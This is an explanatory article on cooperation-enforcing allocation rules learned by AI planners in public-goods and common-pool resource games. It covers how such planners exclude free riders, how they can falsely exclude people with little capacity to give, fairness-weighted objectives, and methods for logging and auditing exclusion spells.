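# Cooperation-enforcing rules learned by AI and the cost of being excluded by them

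## Shared-resource games, punishment and exclusion

Many groups depend on a shared resource, such as a fishery, an irrigation canal, a savings club or a grant fund. Each member can gain by taking the benefit and leaving the upkeep to others, but if enough members do this, the resource fails for everyone. Economists call this a social dilemma. A member who takes but returns little or nothing is a free rider, or defector. Groups defend themselves with rules that fine free riders, give them less or exclude them.

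Until recently, people wrote all of these rules. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now find them through training. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews neural networks that design auctions, set taxes and divide shared funds. A learned rule is an allocation or punishment rule that an AI system finds through such training or writes. Many learned rules for shared resources work by cutting off free riders, temporarily or permanently. This is a problem because a participant who receives nothing has nothing to give back, and so can look exactly like a free rider.

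### The public goods game

The standard laboratory version of the dilemma is the linear public goods game. Four players each receive 10 coins, their endowment for the round, and each decides how many to keep and how many to pay into a common fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund by 1.6 and pays it out in four equal parts, regardless of who contributed. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, used these numbers. A player who gives *c* coins earns

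10 − *c* + 0.4 × (the sum of all four contributions),

because 1.6 divided by four is 0.4. Economists call that 0.4 the marginal per capita return. A coin in the fund is worth 1.6 coins to the group but only 0.4 to the player who gave it, so every coin given leaves the giver 0.6 poorer, whatever the others do. If each player gives either everything or nothing, the earnings are:

| Players who give all 10 coins | Each giver earns | Each free rider earns |
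|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | – |
| 3 | 12 | 22 |
| 2 | 8 | 18 |
| 1 | 4 | 14 |
| 0 | – | 10 |

A giver who switches to free riding moves one row down and one column across, and always gains 6 coins. Four players who care only about their own coins therefore end with 10 each, when they could have had 16. The same problem arises whenever the multiplier is between 1 and the number of players.

Real people do contribute at first, though their contributions often fall towards zero. Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005), in *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment*, put students in groups of 16 with a return of 0.2 per unit given. Contributions averaged 67% of the endowment in the first round, 31% in the third and 8% in the fifteenth and last. This decline is common but not universal. In a much larger set of games, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative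 Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, found average contributions of 73% with no punishment available. Some of their games had a chat window, and in some the coins began in the fund, so free riders had to take them out.

### Stocks that can run out

In the public goods game, everyone receives another 10 coins each round, however badly the last one went. A common-pool resource, by contrast, is a stock that shrinks whenever anyone uses it and regrows only if users leave or return enough of it.

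Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, built a small video-game world in which simulated agents collect apples. Apples regrow faster where more uncollected apples remain nearby, and once a patch is stripped bare, nothing grows there until the game resets. An agent that picks the last apple gets all of it, while everyone shares the loss of future apples, and leaving it earns the agent nothing because another can pick it instead. Agents therefore have an incentive to act against the group's interest, as in a public-goods game. The damage is harder to undo here, though, because a group that stops contributing to a public good can start again in the next round.

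In the classic version of the problem, people take from the shared resource directly. Researchers who want to test rules often put a social planner in charge instead. The planner is a person, an institution or a trained network that applies an allocation rule, which sets what each player receives next based on what the players have done and how much of the resource there is. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource*, tested such planners in a game about a field of flowers, where the stock can never recover from zero. A planner in this game has a reason to be severe that it would lack in a public goods game, because too much patience with free riders can end the game for everyone.

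### Fines, smaller shares and exclusion

A fine takes coins away from the offender. In most experiments, other players pay to impose it. In the games that Alsobay and colleagues ran, each coin a player spent on punishment removed between one and four coins from the target. The team recruited 7,100 participants and compared games with fines against otherwise identical games without them. Fines raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of the endowment but lowered earnings. On a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everybody contributes everything, groups scored 0.71 without fines and 0.63 with them.

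In a second wave, with new settings and eight to twelve repetitions of each, the average score dropped less with fines (from 0.72 to 0.68), and the drop could be chance. The variation between settings is the more reliable result. Fines raised the score by 29% in the best setting and cut it by 44% in the worst, and whether players could talk to one another was the best single predictor of whether fines would help or hurt. Someone who looked only at contributions could have approved of fines in settings where they wiped out nearly half the gains from cooperation.

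Giving one player a smaller share destroys no coins, because the others receive the difference. If the planner pays each player 1.6 coins for every coin that player gave, and nothing for anyone else's, a free rider among three full givers earns 10 instead of the 22 earned under equal division. The givers earn 16 each, so the dilemma is gone. Koster and colleagues tested both methods in 2022 and found that contributions fell over the rounds under equal division and rose under proportional division. The drawback of proportional division is that players who begin with more also receive more.

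Exclusion goes further and removes the offender from the sharing altogether. *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* (Sasaki and Uchida, 2013) presents a mathematical model of how this can leave the excluder richer. If three players give 10 coins each and a fourth gives nothing, the fund pays out 48 coins, which is 12 each when split four ways but 16 each when the free rider is excluded. A fine leaves the punisher poorer, so contributors who let others do the punishing come out ahead and punishment becomes less common. In the model, exclusion can spread even through a population made up almost entirely of free riders, provided that it is cheap and reliable and that spotting a free rider costs next to nothing. The advantage disappears if monitoring is expensive.

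The same arithmetic is a reason to be suspicious of exclusion, because the remaining players gain immediately whether or not the excluded player did anything wrong. If all four players had given their 10 coins, the fund would hold 64, and excluding one of them before the payout would raise each remaining player's share from 16 to 21.3.

An exclusion spell is an unbroken run of rounds in which a player receives nothing usable or cannot take part. It ends with re-inclusion, which is the first usable offer or restored access. *Exclusion and Reintegration in a Social Dilemma* (Solda and Villeval, 2020) studied short spells in groups of four whose members could withdraw units from a common account. Two votes were enough to suspend a member for one round or three, after which the member returned automatically. A suspended player earned 10 units a round, half of what each player would earn if everyone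 in the group withdrew the maximum. When the experimenters set the length, longer suspensions led to better behaviour afterwards. When the group chose the length, this improvement was smaller, and the difference in retaliation between long and short suspensions was larger. Returning players evidently cared about what the length of their suspension implied about the people who had chosen it.

Cinyabuguma and colleagues studied permanent expulsion. If half the current members voted against someone, that person spent the remaining rounds in a second group with half the endowment. The threat of expulsion raised contributions. In sessions where the students had first played without expulsion, contributions began at 83% and climbed to about 98% by the twelfth round. Those groups expelled an average of 4.5 of their 16 members. Everyone expelled was either the lowest contributor at the time or the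 next lowest, expelled together with the lowest. But most of them had contributed something in the round that led to their expulsion, just over 6 units out of 10 on average. Voters were removing people for ranking lowest, and in a generous group even the lowest contributor may give a fair amount.

Who applies a sanction matters, as well as what the sanction is. In the apple world, any agent can act alone to remove another from play for 25 steps by hitting it with a beam. A vote requires agreement, which protects members from one person's grudge but not from a majority's. A planner or a fixed rule responds only to the record of past behavior. *Reciprocity and exclusion in informal financial institutions* describes an experiment on savings clubs whose members take turns receiving the pot. The experiment included both a fixed rule that denied the payout to anyone who had missed a contribution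 and expulsion by two votes.

Outside the laboratory, communities that have managed a resource for a long time tend to use a mix of sanctions. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that in these communities, other users or officials who answer to those users are likely to penalise rule-breakers according to the seriousness and context of the offence. *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* lists this as the principle of graduated sanctions.

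### Grim trigger and forgiveness

In game theory, a player who follows *grim trigger* cooperates until the partner defects once, and then never cooperates again, even if a mistake or a bad harvest caused the defection.

Forgiving strategies punish defection and then resume cooperation. *Tit-for-tat* copies the partner's last move, so a single cooperative move by the partner ends the punishment. *Generous tit-for-tat* also leaves some defections unpunished, and *tit-for-two-tats* retaliates only after two defections in a row.

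A planner can end up with grim trigger, which permanently excludes a player after one defection, without anyone having chosen it or written a rule for exclusion. Suppose each player's next allocation is proportional to what that player returned in the last round. Someone who returns nothing once will receive nothing, and so will have nothing to return in later rounds. Koster and colleagues compared this formula to grim trigger in their 2025 study of the flower field. The player is in a poverty trap, a state of receiving too little to contribute and therefore continuing to receive too little.

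### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, without giving it the right answers. The program acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely. When the program is a social planner, its action is to divide the resource, and its designers choose what the reward measures. Koster and colleagues used players' votes for the rule as the reward in 2022 and total surplus in 2025. Surplus is what a player keeps for private use after contributing.

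Neither reward contains an instruction to punish. If the trained planner excludes people, it does so because exclusion, or something that accompanied it, raised the reward during training. A total of 100 coins also counts the same whether it is spread over four players or held by one.

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at once in the same environment, and each agent's behavior changes the conditions the others face. Perolat and colleagues trained their apple collectors this way, giving each agent its own reward and using no planner.

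### Inequality and capacity

A group's total doesn't show how it was divided, so researchers usually report a measure of inequality beside it. The most common is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, towards 1, when one person has everything. It is the sum of the differences between all pairs of players, with each pair counted twice, divided by twice the number of players times the total. If four players hold 10, 2, 2 and 2 coins, three pairs differ by 8 and the rest by nothing, so the sum is 48 and the coefficient is 48 / (2 × 4 × 16) = 0.375. Koster and colleagues used these endowments in 2022 as their most unequal condition, and likened the resulting inequality to that of contemporary Russia.

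With four players, the Gini coefficient cannot exceed 0.75, even if one player owns everything. A low value may only mean that all the players are equally poor. In the flower-field experiment, equal allocation scored about 0.1 largely because the stock collapsed and nobody earned much.

The Gini coefficient also does not show whether a player who gave little could have given more. Suppose one player holds 4 units and gives 3, while another holds 55 and gives 20. The first looks far less generous by amount, but gave 75% of its holdings, compared with 36% for the second. If a planner divides the next round's resource between them in proportion to the amounts they gave, the poorer player receives 13% of it. If the planner instead uses the share of holdings each gave, the same contributions earn that player 67%.

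Several of the rules that Koster and colleagues compared in 2022 take into account the share of their endowment that players contribute. This is a large improvement on using raw amounts, but it ignores the fact that people cannot give away what they need to live on. Capacity is the most a participant could contribute after meeting unavoidable needs. If both players need 1 unit to get through the round, the poorer one had a capacity of 3 and gave all of it, while the richer one had a capacity of 54 and gave 37%. Excluding the poorer player would be a false exclusion, which means excluding a participant who was contributing as much as capacity allowed. In the expulsion experiment, everyone in the main group had the same 10 units, so the lowest contributor also gave the smallest share. Under unequal endowments, a vote to expel the lowest contributor could remove someone who had given everything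 they could.

Anyone who has to build or judge a learned rule of this kind therefore needs answers to these questions:

1. What did the designers train the rule to maximise, and on whose behaviour?
2. Whom does the trained rule punish, for what, and for how long?
3. Can exclusion arise among the participants themselves, without anyone having designed it?
4. If language models write the rules or vote on them, when do they choose exclusion?
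5. What do the people shut out lose, and what does the group lose with them?
6. Can the rule tell those who cannot contribute from those who will not?
7. Which tests would expose unfair treatment of participants with low capacity?
8. Would a milder rule sustain the same cooperation?

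## Training a rule that divides a shared resource

A person who writes an allocation rule by hand decides directly whom it will exclude, but when the rule is trained, any exclusions follow from the goal the designer chooses for the planner and the players the designer chooses for it to practise on. In their 2025 flower-field study, Koster and colleagues recorded people playing under hand-made rules, trained neural networks to imitate the players, trained a planner on the imitations, and then tested the planner on new people.

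### The flower-field game

Four players depend on a pool that starts at its maximum of 200 flowers. Each round, the planner divides all or part of the pool among them. A player who receives an offer of *e* flowers returns some amount *c* and keeps the surplus, *e* − *c*, as money. Returned flowers grow by a factor of 0.4, so each one adds 1.4 to the pool:

next pool = current pool − (sum of offers) + 1.4 × (sum of returns), up to a maximum of 200.

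Only the flowers that players return grow. Those the planner holds back stay as they are, and any growth beyond 200 flowers is lost. Flowers that players keep leave the game for good, so nobody can save them in good rounds and contribute them later. Players can return only whole flowers, so someone who receives less than one has to keep it and return nothing. Koster and colleagues therefore counted any offer below 1 as an exclusion.

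The players did not know that the game would last 40 rounds. Their bonus depended on surplus only up to a randomly chosen round, which gave them less reason to wait until the end and then take everything.

### Equal and proportional rules

The hand-made rules all come from one formula:

offer = *w* × (equal share of the pool) + (1 − *w*) × (share of the pool proportional to the player's last return).

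The first round is always equal. After that, *w* = 1 gives everyone the same, *w* = 0 makes offers fully proportional, and values in between mix the two. Suppose each player receives 50 flowers from a full pool, three of them return 40, and the fourth returns nothing. The 120 returned flowers grow to 168, which the rules divide as follows:

| Rule | *w* | Each of the three who returned 40 | The free rider |
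|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 42 | 42 |
| Mixed | 0.5 | 49 | 21 |
| Proportional | 0 | 56 | 0 |

The proportional rule can also push out people who do return something. If one player returns half of every offer while the other three return 71.4%, the offer to that player shrinks by 30% each round relative to theirs. After ten rounds, it falls from 25% of the pool to less than 1%. This happens because offers depend on the amount each player returns, and a smaller offer leaves the player with less to return next time.

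Forty groups of people played under each of the three rules. The pool lasted to the final round in 5% of groups with equal offers and 30% with mixed offers, always with all four players still taking part. With proportional offers it lasted in 60% of groups, but never with all four players. The proportional rule produced more surplus than the equal rule and the most unequal earnings of the three.

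### Virtual players

Training a planner takes far more games than people can play, so Koster and colleagues used simulated ones. They adjusted their planner half a million times, using a batch of 256 simulated games each time. To build the simulation, they first collected 537 games played by people. In 303 of these, the pool was divided at random or by the formula above with a randomly chosen *w*. In the other 234, an early prototype of the trained planner divided the pool.

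The virtual players are neural networks trained to predict what a person in these games would do next. Each network receives the information a real player saw, which was the four current offers, the four previous returns and the size of the pool. It predicts which of ten bands, from none of the offer to all of it, the player's return will fall into. The networks keep a memory from round to round, so a virtual player can react to having been cut off earlier.

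The way the team chose the final four virtual players affects how far to trust a planner trained on them. From the networks saved during training, the team picked ones that produced high surplus under the hand-made rules and low surplus under the random rule. This selected for a sensible response to incentives as well as for resemblance to people.

The hand-made rules could not have produced many examples of people returning after an exclusion, because the proportional rule never brings anyone back and the equal rule excludes nobody until the pool is nearly empty. Most of what the virtual players learned about re-inclusion therefore probably came from the random rule and the prototype. The planner could also make patterns of offers that no person in the data had faced.

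### The planner and its test on people

The planner is a graph neural network, which treats the players as points in a network and applies the same calculation to each. If two players swap records, their offers swap too, and everyone receives the same offer in the first round. The planner's inputs are the current size of the pool and the previous round's offers and returns. It outputs five shares that add up to 1, one for each player and one to leave in the pool.

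The last step of the calculation makes every share positive, so this planner never offers anyone nothing. It excludes people by offering them less than one flower. A 2% share is 4 flowers when the pool is full but only 0.4 when the pool is down to 20, so whether a given share excludes a player depends on the size of the pool.

Koster and colleagues trained the planner to maximise the total surplus of all four players over all 40 rounds. They kept the version that scored highest with the virtual players and tried it on 40 new groups of people. It produced about 150% more surplus than the proportional rule, which was the best of the three hand-made rules. The Gini coefficient of earnings was just over 0.2, compared with just under 0.4 under the proportional rule. The pool survived in 65% of games, and in 55% of those games all four players were still taking part at the end. The planner achieved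 this partly by excluding free riders for short periods.

The virtual players had predicted the outcomes closely, which partly answers the worry about unfamiliar offers, but only for this game and for online participants from the UK and the USA. The team later trained new virtual players on 990 games, including ones that people had played under the first planner, and used these players to train a second planner.

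In a last experiment, groups played three games in a row under either the second planner or the proportional rule. Those under the proportional rule read that the field would last indefinitely if everyone kept 29% of each offer. Their surplus still fell from the first game to the third, while surplus under the planner rose. Telling people the sustainable amount was evidently not enough to make them stick to it.

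### Why total surplus ignores exclusion

The 29% figure comes from the growth factor of 1.4. If the planner hands out a full pool of 200 flowers, the players must return at least 200 ÷ 1.4 = 142.9 of them, or 71.4%, to refill it for the next round. The group can keep at most 57.1 flowers, or about 29%, each round without shrinking the pool.

This calculation does not depend on the number of players. Four players can each receive 50 flowers, return 35.7 and keep 14.3. Alternatively, one player can receive all 200, return 142.9 and keep 57.1, while the other three get nothing for the rest of the game. The Gini coefficient is 0 in the first case and 0.75 in the second. Total surplus is 57.1 a round in both, so a planner that maximises surplus rates them equally.

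If such a planner includes people, it must be because of how they behave. Koster and colleagues explain that a low pool recovers fastest if the offers go to the players who return the most, and that once the pool is full, bringing the excluded players back moves the group's average return close to the ideal 71.4%.

That average can be too high as well as too low, because returns beyond 142.9 flowers add nothing to a full pool. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, reports what fraction of their offers virtual players returned in simulations. Players left to sustain the pool alone returned more than necessary on average. When all four players were active, returns were close to the ideal most of the time under the trained planners and well below it under the equal and mixed rules.

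A simplified example shows how this can make temporary exclusion the best policy. Suppose the pool has fallen to 100 and only two players matter: Ana, who always returns 90% of her offer, and Ben, who always returns 55%. If the planner gives everything to Ana, the pool grows by 26% a round and is full after three rounds. If it divides the pool equally, the average return is 72.5% and the pool grows by only 1.5% a round. Once the pool is full, dividing it equally is better. Ana alone would keep 20 flowers a round and the excess growth would be wasted, whereas Ana and Ben together would keep 55 and the pool would still refill.

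| Policy over 40 rounds | Total surplus |
|---|---|
| Include Ben throughout | 1,492 |
| Exclude Ben for three rounds, then include him | 2,073 |
| Exclude Ben permanently | 778 |

A planner that maximises total surplus would therefore bring Ben back, but only because Ana gives more than the pool can use. If she cut her returns to 71.4% once the pool was full, excluding Ben permanently would yield 2,153, more than any policy in the table. And if Ben were as generous as Ana, including him at a full pool would add nothing, since together they would keep the same 20 flowers that she keeps alone. The example also leaves out deterrence, because Ben's behaviour never changes. In the real game, the threat of exclusion might lead him to return more.

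The inclusion that Koster and colleagues observed therefore depended on these players and this game. The same objective is not guaranteed to produce inclusion among people who behave differently.

### Objectives that count who receives what

The most direct remedy is to subtract an inequality penalty from the planner's reward. Koster and colleagues tried this with the second planner and virtual players, using the Gini coefficient of surplus as the penalty. Giving the penalty more weight made earnings more equal but lowered total surplus.

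Alpha-fair objectives build the concern for equality into the sum itself. Engineers devised them for sharing out bandwidth in communication networks. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, applied them to agents in social dilemmas. Instead of adding up each player's total return *x*, the objective adds up

*x*^(1 − α) / (1 − α), or the natural logarithm of *x* when α = 1.

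An extra unit for a player who already has *x* then counts for 1/*x*^α. At α = 0, every unit counts equally, and the objective is the ordinary total. As α rises, units that go to poorer players count for relatively more, and as α tends to infinity, only the worst-off player matters. Xu and colleagues also add a positive constant to every player's return, because otherwise the formula can break down for a player who has nothing.

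With a constant of 1, the objective no longer gives the same score to the two extreme divisions of the surplus from one round of the flower field. The last column shows the smaller total that, shared equally by four players, would score as well as one player keeping 57.1.

| α | Score if four players keep 14.3 each | Score if one player keeps 57.1 | Equal-share total that matches one player keeping 57.1 |
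|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.1 | 61.1 | 57.1 |
| 0.5 | 31.3 | 21.3 | 24.2 |
| 1 | 10.9 | 4.1 | 7.0 |
| 2 | −0.3 | −3.0 | 1.3 |

At α = 1, the planner would give up almost seven-eighths of the surplus to avoid shutting three players out. The constant matters as much as α. Raising it from 1 to 100 increases the matching total at α = 1 from 7 to about 48 and removes most of the protection against exclusion. Anyone judging an alpha-fair rule needs to know both numbers, and how large the constant is compared with what players typically earn.

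Xu and colleagues trained the agents themselves rather than a planner. Each agent collected apples for itself, but all learned to maximise the same alpha-fair sum. In Harvest, which resembles the apple world of Perolat and colleagues, higher values of α generally made the outcome more equal, and the agents collected slightly more apples than agents trained on the plain total. In CleanUp, where an agent has to clean a river before apples will grow, the gain in apples was minimal. Training became unstable above α = 1, because the objective then depends heavily on whichever agent is learning worst.

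The formula also applies to each agent's return over the whole game, so a player whom a planner shuts out for ten rounds and then gives large offers would count the same as one who received steady offers with the same total. A designer who cares about how long players are excluded would have to measure that separately or score each round on its own.

### Simulated players, memory and observation

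The choice of practice players can make a rule harsher than its objective would suggest. The main alternative to imitating people is to simulate players who learn to maximise their own earnings. These players soon stop doing whatever brings a severe punishment, so its severity barely lowers the planner's score in simulation. Real people misread and test rules, so some will trigger the punishment. In a 2022 study of the public goods game, Koster and colleagues found that real players voted for a planner trained on imitations of people over one trained on self-interested players.

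Tacchetti and colleagues point out that imitation misses cases where a whole group shifts from one stable pattern of behaviour to another. They also describe the problem as circular, because designers need a good model of people to train a rule, but can't model how people respond to the rule until people have experienced it.

A third option is to write the players' behaviour by hand. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) simulates 50 players on a network, each belonging to several small pools. Each player looks at a random neighbour and is more likely to copy that neighbour's choice the more the neighbour earned. Players hold savings and pay upkeep every round, and those whose savings fall below a threshold cannot contribute. The planner's reward is the players' average savings.

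Where everyone had the same number of neighbours, this planner mostly divided pools in proportion to contributions, but it shared more equally when a group's savings were low. The flower-field planner did roughly the opposite, giving everyone more as the pool filled. Both planners were maximising a total. A likely reason for the difference is that one decent offer puts a flower-field player who has run out back in the game, while a player on the network needs enough to cover upkeep and get back over the threshold. The comparison is loose, because the flower-field planner responds to the size of the pool and the network planner responds to what players own.

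Training on the network also depended on hand-made rules. Oin and colleagues counted a run as successful if more than 90% of players ended up contributing. None of eight runs succeeded when the planner had no rule to imitate at first, and none succeeded when it first imitated the equal and proportional rules. Seven of eight succeeded once the team added a rule from the flower-field study that shifts between equal and proportional sharing as the pool changes. People had already distilled that rule from an earlier planner, and the new planner's discovery owed a good deal to it.

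Memory affects whether a planner can time a punishment. The flower-field planner had memory, and a version without it performed slightly worse. Even without memory, that planner receives the last offers as well as the last returns, so it can distinguish a player who received 50 flowers and returned none from one who had nothing to return. The proportional rule uses only the returns and treats both players the same. But a planner without memory cannot distinguish a player who has been excluded for one round from one excluded for twenty, unless the size of the pool happens to reveal the difference. Memory also makes a rule harder to explain, and Tacchetti and colleagues note that the designers of the 2022 planner left it out for that reason.

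A planner can only use what it observes. The network planner observed each player's savings, contribution and number of neighbours, and the Gini coefficient for the whole population. Savings influenced its decisions most in networks where everyone had the same number of neighbours. The flower-field planner did not observe anyone's accumulated earnings, although with memory it could in principle have worked them out. Neither planner had information about an individual's unavoidable needs beyond what the simulation gave everyone by formula.

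### Training against learners, or on votes alone

The virtual players in the flower-field study do not change between games, whereas real people learn how a rule works and adapt to it. If the planner and players learn at the same speed, the planner is always adjusting to behaviour that has already changed. *The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem with two nested loops. In the inner loop, the planner's rule stays fixed while simulated players, starting from random habits, take ten learning steps to increase their own earnings. In the outer loop, the planner changes its rule to raise the players' average earnings over that whole learning period, then repeats the process with new players.

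This method rewards the planner for how its offers affect players' later behavior, so a low payout to a free rider can be worthwhile if it leads to larger contributions a few steps later. The method outperformed equal division and two kinds of proportional division, both in simulation and in a test with 236 groups of people. The human evidence is somewhat weak because 39% of the responses were random substitutes for people who had dropped out. The team removed these responses before the analysis. Players also received a new endowment at every step, so none could fall into a poverty trap, and the experiment cannot show whether a planner of this kind would leave people in one.

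*HCMD-zero* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) trained a planner without a chosen measure of welfare or any hand-made rules. Groups of four played two public goods games under the same planner, which began with a random rule, and voted for the game they preferred. Because the rule was identical, the games differed only through chance differences in how people played. The team trained virtual players to imitate people's contributions and votes, then had copies of the planner compete for the virtual players' votes. They repeated the cycle seven times, with 1,656 people in total. The final rule won 54.3% of real votes against one that pays players according to the share of their endowment they contribute, a narrow lead that could be due to chance.

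The rule became harsher over the cycles. In one condition, a player with 10 coins faced three players with 8 coins each. If the richer player gave nothing and the others gave 2 each, the richer player still received about 17% of the fund after the fourth cycle, but only 6.1% after the seventh. By the end, the rule had something close to a threshold, below which contributions earned almost nothing. The threshold emerged from repeated competition for majority approval, in which a player below it has only one vote in four. Nobody had asked for it, and no hand-made rule had supplied it.

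## Finding out how a trained rule punishes

The flower-field planner's learned rule is stored as numbers in a neural network, and reading them would not show whom the planner cuts off or for how long. Tacchetti and colleagues describe this as a common drawback of deep reinforcement learning, which can produce very flexible rules that are hard to interpret. An investigator has to infer the rule from what the planner does, either in ordinary games or in deliberately altered ones.

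Experiment 1 of the 2025 flower-field study is a good case to learn from because the planner ran alongside three hand-made rules whose punishments follow from a formula. A method for finding out how a rule punishes should give the right answer for those three before anyone trusts it on the planner.

### Outcomes under each rule

Koster and colleagues assigned 160 groups of four at random, 40 to each rule, and gave them no description of how the manager of the field decided on its offers. With the published percentages converted into numbers of games, the outcomes were:

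| Rule | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Games that ended with all four players active | Gini coefficient of earnings | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2 of 40 | 2 | about 0.1 | lowest |
| Mixed | 12 of 40 | 12 | about 0.1 | above equal |
| Proportional | 24 of 40 | 0 | just under 0.4 | best of the hand-made rules |
| Learned | 26 of 40 | about 14 | just over 0.2 | about 2.5 times proportional |

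The 14 in the last row is calculated from two published figures: 65% of the 40 games lasted, which is 26 games, and 55% of these ended with all four players still in, which is about 14. But the 55% may be a share of all 40 games, in which case the right number is 22. Twenty-two out of 40 is exactly 55%, whereas 14 out of 26 is 54% and 15 out of 26 is 58%. The team has released its data, so readers can check the number.

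The mixed rule kept everyone in for 12 games without training, so 14 games under the learned rule would be hardly any improvement, while 22 would be a large one. The average number of active players over the whole game gives reason for caution, because it was higher under the learned rule than under the equal and proportional rules, but not reliably higher than under the mixed rule.

The learned rule kept the field alive in only two more games than the proportional rule, but it produced two and a half times the surplus. Most of the gain must therefore have come from how people played while the field was alive.

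The Gini column is the easiest to misread. By that measure alone, the equal rule scores better than the learned one, although 38 of its 40 fields died. If all four players keep everything in the first round, each earns 50 flowers, the field dies, and the coefficient is 0. In a game that lasts, the players might earn 850, 680, 450 and 300. The coefficient is then 0.21, close to the learned rule's average, but the poorest player has six times what each player earned when the field died.

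A collapse can also push the coefficient the other way. In the network simulations of Oin and colleagues, equal division destroyed cooperation on all four types of network and left average holdings near zero. On three of them, the coefficient fell to nearly 0 because everyone was equally poor. On the fourth, it was close to 1 because very few players still held anything.

Koster and colleagues separated the games that lasted from those that collapsed. Under the proportional rule, games with more surplus were also more unequal in both sets, with correlations of 0.69 and 0.89. Under the learned rule, the correlation was 0.81 among games that collapsed but −0.5 among games that lasted, where games with more surplus were more equal. The learned rule's average correlation of just over 0.2 therefore combines two different kinds of game. The correlations are rough because there were only 26 games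 of one kind and 14 of the other.

Lasting 40 rounds is also a modest standard. Koster and colleagues ran simulated games of up to 1,000 rounds with virtual players. Fields survived an average of 271 rounds under the learned rule, 105 under the proportional rule and 32 under the equal rule. Many of the fields still alive in round 40 of the human games would presumably have died later.

### Logging exclusion spells

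The outcomes do not show how the planner treated players during the game. The most direct way to find out is to log every exclusion spell in the records. Koster and colleagues counted a spell as starting when a player who had received at least one flower in the previous round received less than one. Because players could not return part of a flower, an excluded player's recorded return is zero in every round of a spell.

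In the log, the learned rule often excluded people, but usually for only about one to five rounds. It then tended to bring them back with a fairly generous offer. Koster and colleagues think the purpose was to coax players back into contributing, and they compare the pattern to forgiving strategies such as generous tit-for-tat.

A made-up record for one player shows what such a spell looks like and how to read it:

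| Round | Flowers in the pool | Offer to this player | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 120 | 30 | 0 |
| 6 | 90 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 7 | 104 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 8 | 132 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 9 | 165 | 45 | 33 |

The player kept all 30 flowers in round 5, and the planner responded by excluding them for three rounds. In round 9 it offered them 45 flowers, which is more than an equal share of a quarter of the pool. The record shows four returns of zero, but only the one in round 5 was a choice. Counting zeros, or using any automatic score based on returns alone, would therefore make this player look like a persistent free rider.

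The proportional rule never makes an offer like the one in round 9. Under that rule, the whole pool goes out each round, so the next pool is 1.4 times the sum of the returns, up to 200 flowers. A player who returned *c* out of a total of *C* is then offered

1.4 × *c* while the pool is below its maximum, or 200 × *c* / *C* once it is full.

Players cannot return more than they received, so *C* is at most 200 and the offer is never smaller than *c*. Anyone who returns at least one flower therefore gets at least one in the next round. Only a return of zero leads to exclusion, which is permanent, as under grim trigger.

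That is misleading, because the proportional rule can also exclude players who are not complete free riders. In the earlier example, one player returns half of every offer while the other three return 71.4%. Rounded down to whole flowers, this player's returns are 25, 17, 11, 7, 4, 2 and 1. The next offer is 1.4 flowers, half of which rounds down to zero, and the player is excluded from round 9. The player has given back 67 flowers in total, but a log of only the last return would show zero.

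The equal and mixed rules help check the method because neither is meant to exclude anyone. The equal rule offers everyone at least one flower as long as the pool holds four or more. The mixed rule offers even a complete free rider an eighth of the pool, which is at least one flower as long as the pool holds eight or more. Almost every exclusion in the logs for these two rules must therefore have happened when the pool was running out or already empty.

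Koster and colleagues found that the average spell of exclusion was significantly shorter under the learned rule than under each of the three hand-made rules, with the largest statistical difference against the equal rule. But long spells under the equal rule are a sign of collapse, not punishment, so we can learn much about forgiveness only from the comparison with the proportional rule. The learned rule's log has the same problem, because 14 of its 40 fields died and shut out whoever was left. A good log records whether each spell ended with re-inclusion, the collapse of the pool or the end of the game.

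The end of the game cuts some spells of exclusion short. A player excluded in round 37 can be out for at most four rounds, even if the planner would never have brought that player back. Suppose a log contains five spells. Three ended with the player's return, after two, two and three rounds, and the other two were still running when the game ended, after four and 30 rounds. Four of the five spells lasted fewer than five rounds, but only three of the five players came back, so the recorded lengths could make the planner look more lenient than it is. Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends before every patient has recovered, and their statistical methods for unfinished cases would work here.

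Short spells of exclusion can also add up. A player excluded for three rounds out of every six misses half the game. A group average doesn't show how the missed turns are distributed. If a four-player game of 40 rounds had an average of 3.5 active players, the group missed 20 turns in total. Each player might have missed five, or one player might have missed all 20. An investigator therefore needs each player's total as well as the average length of a spell.

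Logs can also show whom the planner excludes. Koster and colleagues plotted the length of each spell of exclusion against what the player had returned just before it. The learned planners excluded some people who had just made a sizable return, which is less reassuring than the comparison with generous tit-for-tat suggests. A simpler rule that the team later derived from the planners' behaviour did not do this.

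The planner has memory, so it may have been punishing something that happened earlier. A return of 25 flowers is also large in absolute terms but poor if the offer was 80. And when the pool is nearly empty, even a respectable share of it can be less than one flower. Logging the player's last few offers and returns and the size of the pool would help to distinguish these explanations. Without that information, nobody can rule out that the planner made mistakes.

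Two gaps in the data limit what the study's logs can show. The team collected no demographic information, so no one can check whether some kinds of people spent more time excluded than others. The team also discarded the games in which anyone dropped out, about 10% of the total. Someone with nothing to do for several rounds may be more likely to leave, in which case the discarded games would include some of the worst exclusions. Anyone running a similar test should count the drop-outs under each rule.

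### Comparing offers with earlier and later returns

A log of spells covers only the rounds in which the planner was harshest. To see how it treated people the rest of the time, Koster and colleagues used a lagged regression, a statistical model that estimates how strongly each offer is related to what the same player returned in the same round, the four rounds before it, and the four rounds after it, with each round estimated separately.

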